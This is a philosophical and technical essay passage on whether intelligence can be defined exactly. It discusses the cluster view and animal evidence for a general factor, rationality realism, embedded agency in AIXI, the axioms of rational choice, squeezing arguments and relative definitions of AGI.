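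We could test Gallie's idea by removing the disputed word. Suppose Chollet wrote only about learning efficiently, and Legg and Hutter only about earning reward in many environments. They could then study both properties without deciding which one to call "intelligence". People might argue about the name forever, as Gallie would expect, but researchers could still define either property exactly.

### One ability or a cluster?

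Another argument is that intelligence is a cluster of separate abilities with no common core. Animal studies are relevant because natural selection might be expected to produce such a cluster. *Intra-individual variation in performance on novel variants of similar tasks* explains that biologists usually think mental abilities evolved to solve particular problems in an animal's surroundings or social life. Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik (2017), in *The evolution of general intelligence*, therefore call general intelligence a major evolutionary puzzle.

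*A Modular Mind?* reviews evidence for separate abilities. In people, some abilities develop unusually early, and brain damage can impair one ability while sparing others. The paper also cites data on chimpanzees that a single factor couldn't explain. But it reports that a general factor accounted for 23% to 44% of the variation in mice, similar to the share in people. *General Intelligence in Another Primate* supports a general factor in tamarins, a group of small South American monkeys. Flaim and Blaisdell (2024) found evidence for one in pigeons in *Evidence for a general cognitive structure in pigeons (Columba livia)*.

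Much of the animal evidence is weaker than these results suggest. A study of pheasants, *A single factor explanation for associative learning performance on colour discrimination problems*, reviews three earlier searches for a general factor. Of the 15 correlations in each, 8, 6 and 12 were below 0.25. Such studies typically have fewer than twenty animals. With twenty animals, the correlation between two unrelated tests will be above 0.25 or below −0.25 more than a quarter of the time. Six unrelated tests will typically produce a first component that accounts for about 30% of the variation by chance, though usually with both positive and negative loadings.

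Small, noisy studies don't support the cluster view either. The pheasants' results on similar colour tasks were mostly only weakly correlated. If scores on two versions of much the same puzzle barely correlate, a low correlation between different puzzles may reflect poor measurement rather than separate abilities.

Better data might still not reveal a common core. Arden and Zietsch (2017) make this point in the title of *An all-positive correlation matrix is not evidence of domain-general intelligence*, and Thomson's overlapping processes could produce such correlations without a common core. *Age-related effects on a hierarchical structure of canine cognition* describes its common factor in dogs as so far "only a statistical construct". Its researchers looked for a link with curiosity, but such a link might only mean that curious dogs had more chances to learn. The causes may also differ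 between species, since other animals may rely more on learned associations where people use rules.

Suppose the cluster view is right. It would count against measuring intelligence with a single number, but a definition needn't produce one. We could say that A is at least as intelligent as B if A scores at least as high on every ability in the cluster. This is exact and needs no weights. Here are three made-up agents:

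| Agent | Memory | Planning | Learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 5 | 7 |
| B | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| C | 8 | 2 | 6 |

A ranks above B, but neither A nor C ranks above the other because C has the better memory. Adding another ability to the list could remove the ranking of A over B, but it could never put B above A. This definition is more stable in that respect than universal intelligence, where changing the reference machine can reverse a ranking.

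A definition without weights leaves many pairs of agents unranked. If the cluster has ten unrelated abilities, the chance that one of two randomly chosen agents is ahead on all ten is 2 × (1/2)¹⁰, or 1 in 512. If every pair of abilities correlates at 0.5, roughly as human tests do, and the scores follow bell curves, the chance rises to 2 in 11. Correlated abilities therefore make such a definition more useful, even if no single capacity causes the correlations.

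Researchers could also define generality separately from any particular ability. *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* proposes a metric for how general a single agent is, which the general factor doesn't measure. But researchers still have to choose which abilities or tasks to include, and the cluster view has no rule for choosing them.

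### Is intelligence like momentum or like fitness?

In September 2018 the AI researcher Richard Ngo started a debate about whether a simple theory of intelligence exists. According to *Something like realism about rationality*, he used "realism about rationality" for the view that reasoning and intelligence are "more like momentum than like fitness". Momentum is mass times velocity, and physicists can prove things about it. Fitness is just as important in biology, but nobody can write a simple equation for an organism's fitness in terms of more basic traits, because it depends on the whole organism and its environment.

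Ngo suspected that intelligence was more like fitness, because human brains, animal brains and neural networks are all messy. He granted that people can handle many problems their ancestors never faced, which is some evidence for a simple theory of intelligence. But animals can also do well in new environments, and that doesn't make fitness easier to formalise.

Vanessa Kosoy replied that a simple general theory can cover complicated individual cases. We expect a fairly simple theory of which continents are possible, even though we don't expect a simple equation for the coastline of Africa. Similarly, a theory of all possible minds might be simple although each brain is complicated. She added that fitness already has a workable mathematical definition in terms of descendants. Ngo answered that one could equally define intelligence as expected performance on a broad set of tasks, but that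 this only specifies what to measure, whereas he wanted a model of how intelligence works.

Ngo's answer still allows for an agreed definition of intelligence, even if intelligence is like fitness. A concept can have a settled definition without a simple theory of what produces it, and fitness itself has a workable definition.

However, an animal's environment determines how much strength matters to its fitness compared with camouflage, and biologists can see the result by counting descendants. The counting takes some care, since ten sterile offspring will produce no grandchildren. But nothing in nature determines how much chess should count toward intelligence compared with conversation, so people who define intelligence have to choose the weights themselves.

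Kosoy argued more ambitiously that rationality is more fundamental than physics, because we use it to discover physics, and so it should have a simple theory. This argument seems weak. As Ngo replied, we can use mathematics to analyse noughts and crosses, even though mathematics is much more complicated than the game.

Another participant noted that algorithms often become more complicated as they improve. The school method for multiplying two square tables of numbers with n rows takes about n³ steps, and the methods that take about n^2.8 or n^2.4 steps are harder to describe. Better minds might be more complicated in the same way. Kosoy thought there could still be a theory of how performance depends on complexity. Legg's short proof that powerful predictors must be complex supports her, because it suggests that the theory of minds could be simple even if every powerful mind is complex.

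Others doubted that the comparison with momentum mattered so much. Abram Demski, who worked on theories of agents at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thought rationality was probably closer to fitness but still wanted to find rationality's equivalent of the theory of evolution. Rohin Shah asked whether such a theory would be precise enough to build on. Engineers can build a search engine from logic gates because they can almost always rely on each gate to work as specified. With a rougher theory, errors accumulate as people build more layers on it. Shah's doubt is about how useful a theory would be, so it bears on Carnap's criterion of fruitfulness, but it doesn't show that no exact definition exists.

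Ngo later narrowed his objection to the idea of perfect rationality. One animal can be fitter than another, but it is unclear what perfect fitness would mean. A perfectly fit organism might live forever or have unlimited offspring. Similarly, one agent may be more intelligent than another even if there is no such thing as a perfectly intelligent agent. AIXI illustrates the problem, since which version of AIXI ranks highest depends on the reference machine.

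By 2025 Ngo had changed his mind. In a comment on Alex_Altair's *Agent foundations* (2025), a post about the mathematical study of agents, he wrote that he now endorsed something very close to rationality realism. He also thought researchers should treat sociology and ethics much more like physics. The comment gives no detailed argument, so it is better evidence that the question remains open than that the realists are right.

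Another commenter on the post argued that computation may be "sort of a one-off" in how neatly it can be formalised, and that people remember the few elegant theories that turned out to be useful and forget the rest. A third commenter replied that information theory and Einstein's account of simultaneity also began with abstract thinking, and that most experiments are forgotten too. These examples show that computation isn't the only success, but not that intelligence will be another. Alex_Altair acknowledges that researchers are still working out which mathematical objects to study.

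### If a formal concept replaces the everyday one

Many of these objections are weaker if, as Carnap allowed, a definition doesn't have to match everything people mean by "intelligence". Turing similarly declined to define "think" by ordinary usage and replaced the question with a different one. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* takes the same approach to AGI, focusing on what the concept would have to do to be useful rather than what the term really means.

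This reply can be too convenient. If a formula ranks a simple learning program above a person, the formula's defenders can always say that the everyday concept was wrong. The reply is worth little unless they say in advance what would count as a failure of the formula.

Getting the clear cases wrong should count against a definition of intelligence. Zoologists could exclude whales from "fish" because the new concept still covered trout and herring. Similarly, a measure of intelligence can give surprising results for bacteria or chess programs, but it should rank an agent that learns and plans above one that does nothing. Universal intelligence fails this test on some reference machines, so its defenders need a reason to exclude those machines other than disliking the result.

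A definition should also count as a failure if nobody can do anything new with it. Researchers have proved theorems about universal intelligence, but some of the most important are about its defects. The definition would be more useful if it let researchers predict how an unfamiliar system will behave, or prove that no system of a certain kind can do a certain task.

Whether a definition fails can also depend on its purpose, as with Shannon's measure of information. A measure of learning efficiency might suit researchers comparing how systems learn, but it would be a poor choice for a regulator worried about what a system can already do, because a system could be dangerous without learning anything new.

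The best outcome might be several definitions of intelligence. In everyday speech, "heavy" can refer to an object's mass, weight or density. A lead pellet weighs less than a pillow, although lead is a heavier material than feathers. Physicists defined all three properties and didn't have to decide which one was really heaviness. If researchers divided intelligence in the same way, for example into learning efficiency and present competence, each part could have an exact definition, although the attempt to find one definition for the whole would still have failed.

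## What would have to be proved or agreed for definitions to converge?

Even if researchers split intelligence into several concepts, they would still have to agree on a definition of each. They could reach agreement by settling exactly what kind of thing they are analysing, by finding axioms that only one definition satisfies, or by showing that the everyday concept lies between two exact ones. They could also agree to define intelligence only relative to stated tasks and goals. They would have more reason to agree if they needed a definition to solve an important problem.

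### Agents that are part of the world

Turing analysed a clerk working by rote, following rules that stay the same whatever the clerk writes. Legg and Hutter similarly separate the agent from its environment. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare AIXI to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but doesn't believe the game is simulating them.

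Real agents are part of the environment they act in. A robot can run out of power, damage its own computer or buy more memory. If it buys memory and then performs better, we could credit the old robot with a clever purchase or say that a new agent has replaced it. Legg and Hutter's formula scores a fixed agent, so it doesn't determine which description to use.

AIXI also can't consider that it might be part of the world. It considers only environments that a program can compute, and no program can compute AIXI, so none of its hypotheses describes a world that contains AIXI. The usual guarantee that its predictions become accurate doesn't cover such a world.

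Wyeth and Hutter study the most direct repair, which they call joint AIXI. Joint AIXI treats its own actions and observations as a single sequence and uses Solomonoff's method to predict both. Its actions then become evidence about the world. Suppose it has two equally likely hypotheses. On one, it presses the left button nine times in ten and the lamp is broken. On the other, it presses left one time in ten and the lamp works. After pressing left once, it is 90% confident that the lamp is broken, even though it hasn't looked at the lamp. Ordinary AIXI would stay at 50%, because it doesn't treat its own actions as evidence.

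Researchers had usually assumed, without proof, that joint AIXI fails. Wyeth and Hutter prove a failure in about the simplest possible environment, which returns each action to the agent as its reward. For some infinite sequences of actions, the probability that joint AIXI gives to the right reward repeatedly falls well short of 1. But only an adversary with uncomputable powers could choose such a sequence, and joint AIXI might never choose one itself.

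The failure also has a partial fix. Some of the programs behind the predictions stop producing output, so the probabilities add up to less than 1. If we rescale them to add up to 1, joint AIXI's predictor eventually learns every deterministic computable environment, whatever actions an adversary picks. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that this result extends to environments that involve chance, but the question is open.

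*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* proposes a more thorough repair. It describes a universe as one program that produces both the agent's actions and its observations, and it requires the agent's list of possible universes to include universes that contain the agent. Adding the missing universe isn't enough, because the agent's best action depends on the list, so a longer list may produce a different agent whose universe is also missing.

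The paper solves this with an oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions no Turing machine can. Programs can query the oracle for the probability the agent assigns to the next bit, and the agent's predictions average over programs that use the same oracle. This self-reference can lead to paradox. For example, a program can query a similar oracle from 2015 about whether the program will output 1 more than half the time, then do the opposite. The oracle avoids a contradiction by answering at random, so the program outputs 1 exactly half the time. The new paper proves that a consistent version of its own oracle exists. It also proves that the list includes universes with agents that plan further ahead and more accurately over time, so these agents' predictions eventually become accurate.

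This is progress, but it doesn't yet give intelligence a subject as definite as Turing's clerk. The agents are uncomputable and must all share one oracle, and the theory leaves out agents that rewrite themselves. It also still depends on the choice of reference machine. For agents that plan a fixed number of steps ahead, the paper adapts Leike and Hutter's dogmatic prior to build a machine and an environment in which the agent never comes to act optimally, even by its own beliefs. Being part of the world can make this problem worse, because the agent may take any departure from its policy as evidence that it lives in a bad universe.

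Researchers would also have to agree on what makes a choice good. Suppose two copies of a program each decide whether to cooperate. They get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. Defecting scores higher whatever the other copy does, so causal decision theory recommends it. But the copies will choose alike, so each gets 3 by cooperating and only 1 by defecting. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* favors cooperating. People who disagree about which choice is better could also disagree about whether a cooperator or a defector is more intelligent.

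Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring went furthest in removing the boundary between agent and environment. In their model, the agent is only a collection of bits on the environment's tape. Wyeth and Hutter think this model seems to capture every problem of being part of the world, but that it assumes too little to be a convincing theory of intelligence. Nobody has found a list of obvious limits, like the one Turing gave for computation, that applies to an agent its surroundings can change.

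### Axioms about choice and belief

Shannon found conditions that only one measure of uncertainty meets, apart from the choice of unit. There are similar theorems about rational choice. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern considered a person choosing between gambles and assumed four things:

- The person can compare any two gambles.
- Someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
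- If B lies between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Mixing two gambles with the same third gamble, in the same proportions, doesn't change which of them the person prefers.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that a person whose preferences satisfy their axioms chooses as if maximising expected utility. Suppose Ann prefers apples to bananas and bananas to cherries, and finds a banana exactly as good as a 70% chance of an apple and a 30% chance of a cherry. If an apple has a utility of 1 and a cherry 0, a banana has a utility of 0.7 for Ann. Ben ranks the fruits the same way but finds a banana as good as a 20% chance of an apple and an 80% chance of a cherry, so a banana has a utility of 0.2 for him. Both satisfy the axioms. As abramdemski explains in *VNM Theorem*, the theorem shows only that some utility function fits a person's preferences.

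Leonard Savage's theorem of 1954 also derives probabilities from preferences. If someone prefers a bet that pays $100 if it rains tomorrow to one that pays $100 if it doesn't, Savage's method gives rain a probability above one half. In 1946 the physicist Richard Cox had started instead from degrees of belief. He assumed that they are numbers, and that different correct ways of working out the same belief give the same number. He showed that, under some further technical conditions, these numbers must follow the laws of probability once suitably rescaled.

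According to *Decision Theory, Philosophical Perspectives*, theorems like Savage's and von Neumann and Morgenstern's give the most compelling arguments for maximising expected utility. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* explains that the theory concerns how a person's attitudes "cohere together", so someone with foolish attitudes, such as certainty that the moon is made of cheese, can still satisfy every axiom. The encyclopedia's *Notes to Decision Theory* add that the probabilities Savage derives needn't be the person's actual beliefs.

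Without a limit on goals, the axioms don't rule out any policy. An agent that never does anything maximises its expected utility if we assign a utility of 1 to every history in which it does nothing and 0 to all the others. We can construct a similar utility function for any other policy. To rank agents, we therefore have to specify the goals and the starting probabilities, the parts of universal intelligence that people dispute most.

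Even with those in place, researchers can disagree about how to add up the results. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* describes a choice between a safe action that earns 1 and a risky one that earns 2 but has an even chance of ending the interaction first. The first reward counts for a half, the second for a quarter, and so on. If an ending means death, always playing safe is worth 1 and always taking the risk is worth 2/3. But AIXI's hypotheses can also stop because a program has failed to produce a prediction. If we ignore these failures and rescale the remaining probabilities to add up to 1, always taking the risk is worth 2.

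Not everyone accepts the axioms, either. Many people prefer $1 million for certain to a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Many of them also prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. Making both choices breaks the fourth axiom, because the two decisions differ only in an 89% chance that yields $1 million in the first and nothing in the second, whichever option one picks. Under a definition of intelligence based on the axioms, these choices would count against the people who make them, though some stand by their choices after hearing the argument.

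### Trapping the concept between two exact ones

The logician Georg Kreisel found a way to prove something about an informal concept without first replacing it. *On the methodology of informal rigour* (2021) traces his argument to a paper of 1967. His example was validity in first-order logic. Informally, a formula is valid if it is true however we interpret its non-logical terms. Kreisel trapped this idea between two exact concepts:

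1. Every provable formula is valid, because the axioms are plainly valid and the rules of proof plainly preserve validity.
2. Every valid formula is true in every structure, where a structure is a set of objects with relations between them. A structure in which the formula was false would be a counterexample.

Gödel proved in 1929 that every formula true in all structures is provable, so the provable formulas, the valid formulas and the formulas true in all structures are the same. For example, "if everyone loves someone, then there is someone whom everyone loves" is false in a structure of two people who each love only themselves, so it is neither valid nor provable.

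The result isn't trivial, because mathematicians also use formulas to talk about all sets at once, and there are too many sets to form a set. A formula might conceivably be true in every structure but false of the whole universe of sets. Kreisel's argument rules this out. Dershowitz and Gurevich's work on the Church–Turing thesis follows the same pattern, placing effective methods between Turing machines and methods that satisfy their axioms.

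Chow (2016), in *Counterfactuals in relative computability theory*, points out that only the part of a squeezing argument about exact concepts is mathematics. Someone still has to affirm that the informal concept lies between those exact concepts. *Squeezing arguments and the plurality of informal notions* argues that squeezing arguments don't even capture a single informal notion of validity.

We can try the method on "A is at least as intelligent as B". A natural sufficient condition is that A earns at least as much reward as B in every computable environment. A natural necessary condition is that A earns at least as much in at least one. To complete the argument, we would need a theorem that any pair of agents meeting the necessary condition also meets the sufficient one.

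The theorem is false. For any two agents that behave differently, Leike and Hutter's environments can favour either one, so the weak condition always holds and the strong one never does. The attempt therefore gives no information about how such agents compare.

Replacing the computable environments with a short list of abilities helps a little, but for many pairs of agents, neither would rank above the other, as in any ranking without weights. People would also have to agree on the list.

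Defining "intelligent" as a yes-or-no property runs into a different problem, which is that researchers disagree about what is necessary and what is sufficient. A rock has no intelligence, so responding to one's surroundings seems necessary. Being able to learn any human job as quickly as a skilled person seems sufficient. Thermostats, bees and chess programs meet the first condition but not the second. To narrow the gap, we could make learning necessary, but Choi's definition allows for systems that no longer learn. Or we could make success in many environments sufficient, but Wang would reject that because of AIXI. Kreisel could rely on readers to accept both of his first two steps, but researchers reject those steps here, so a better theorem wouldn't help.

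### A definition that is relative on purpose

Computability has a relative version. If a Turing machine can use an oracle that determines whether any given program will ever stop, it can compute functions that no ordinary Turing machine can. Logicians call these functions computable relative to that oracle, and two logicians who choose different oracles aren't disagreeing.

Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, treats general intelligence in this way. An agent is never simply an AGI. It is an AGI relative to a family of tasks, a probability for each task, a scoring rule and a budget of resources such as time and memory. Once someone has specified these, the agent has to satisfy nine axioms:

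| Axiom | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Breadth | The agent reaches a set score on most tasks |
| Adaptivity | It reaches a set score on most new tasks after limited practice |
| Transfer | Earlier practice on other tasks raises its average score |
| Compositionality | If it can do two tasks, it can usually do them combined, with modestly more resources |
| Robustness | Permitted changes to a task rarely lower its score much |
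| Autonomy | It can usually work from high-level goals |
| Tool use | Access to tools raises its average score |
| Calibration | Its confidence matches how often it succeeds |
| Constraint adherence | It rarely breaks the stated rules |

Some of these requirements are odd. An agent that got full marks on every task from the start, without tools, would fail two of them, because neither practice nor tools could raise its score.

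Majumdar's first theorem is that the same agent can qualify as general under one set of task probabilities and fail under another. A system that translates well but can't plan a journey might pass if nearly all the tasks are translation and fail if nearly all are journey planning. Another theorem is that an agent's lowest average score, over every weighting of a finite list of tasks, is its score on its worst task. Both are almost trivial to prove, but they show that "general" has no fixed meaning until someone chooses the tasks.

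Majumdar's claim that arbitrarily small changes in the task probabilities can disqualify an agent holds only for agents close to the permitted failure rate. Suppose an agent may fail 5% of the time. If it always fails some task, we can disqualify it by making that task 6% of the total, but this can take a change larger than the permitted failure rate. An agent that fails 1% of the time will still qualify after any change that moves 1% of the probability, since it will then fail at most 2% of the time.

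The theorem against universal robustness has a similar flaw. Under the theorem, an agent fails the robustness axiom if a permitted change has any chance of lowering the agent's score too much. But the axiom allows some failures, so the proof works only if that allowance is zero.

A further theorem limits how much an agent's expected score on practice tasks can differ from its expected score on new tasks drawn with the same probabilities. If training leaves the agent with about 72 bits of information about 10,000 practice tasks, the two scores will be within 0.1 of each other. With 100 practice tasks, the limit would be 1, which rules out nothing. The theorem only concerns how well scores on old tasks predict scores on new ones of the same kind, although Majumdar presents it as a limit on how far skills can transfer.

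If everyone accepted Majumdar's form of definition but chose their own tasks, goals and budgets, some confusion would disappear. Two people who disagree about whether a system is an AGI might find that they had different tasks in mind, and someone predicting AGI by a certain year would have to say what would count. People could also roughly convert scores from one definition to another. If scores run from 0 to 1 and two sets of probabilities differ by a tenth, an agent's average scores on them differ by at most 0.1, though two similar agents could still change order.

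This is not settled in the way computability is. Everyone agrees on ordinary computability, which is the case with no oracle, but there is no obvious way to define intelligence without choosing a set of tasks.

Theorems about oracles also tend to hold for every oracle. For example, whatever the oracle, there is a function that machines using it can't compute. Researchers have few results of comparable depth that hold for every choice of tasks and goals. Agreement on the form of the definition alone would make intelligence more like provability than like computability. Not everyone agrees on the form, either. Chollet's measure counts what a system knew before it started learning, and Majumdar's budget doesn't include that.

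### A problem that needs the definition

The Entscheidungsproblem gave logicians a reason to define an effective method. A problem that nobody could solve without defining intelligence might create similar pressure.

One candidate is verification, but Majumdar argues that no program can correctly decide, for every possible agent, whether it is an AGI, even relative to fixed tasks and budgets. He relies on Rice's theorem, which says that no program can decide, for every program, whether it has a given property of behaviour, unless all programs have that property or none do. For any program P, we can build an agent that first runs P and then acts like an agent that qualifies as an AGI. This agent qualifies only if P stops, so a program that could identify every AGI correctly could also tell which programs stop, which no Turing machine can do.

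The argument doesn't work when agents have time limits, as Majumdar's do. If P uses up the time, the agent fails, and the examiner can discover this by running it until the limit. With finitely many tasks of limited length, an examiner could in principle run the agent on all of them and work out its scores. The scores are therefore decidable, though computing them might take longer than the age of the universe.

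Even a corrected theorem wouldn't require a definition of intelligence. Rice's theorem also applies to properties that have nothing to do with intelligence, such as answering 7 when given 3. The proof does require an exact account of what an examiner can compute, which Turing already supplied.

Majumdar also concludes that an AI can't safely improve itself by certifying its successors as AGIs, because it can't decide every case. But it doesn't need to decide every case if it accepts only the successors it can prove are good enough and rejects the rest, including some good ones. Similarly, we can prove that the truth-table method always finishes, although no program can decide for every method whether it finishes.

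Impossibility results about learning are closer to what is needed. Legg's proof that no computable predictor learns every computable sequence covers all such predictors, much as Turing's proof covers all methods. But Legg needed only definitions of "predictor" and "learn", which were already exact, and the theorem's usefulness does not depend on the concept of intelligence.

A better candidate might be whether a less intelligent agent can reliably check the work of a more intelligent one. Checking an answer is sometimes much easier than finding it. It takes some searching to discover that 8,633 is 89 × 97, but only one multiplication to confirm it. To prove that some kinds of work can't be reliably checked by any less intelligent agent, we would need to know exactly which agents count as less intelligent. The answer could depend on the definition. An agent with a higher average score may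 still be worse at the task being checked, and if we require it to be better at every task, most pairs of agents can't be ranked.

So far, researchers have studied such questions without settling what intelligence is. For example, computer scientists have proved that a checker with limited time can verify some claims made by a prover with unlimited computing power, if the checker can ask questions and choose some of them at random. They compared the two by computing time, which they already knew how to define.
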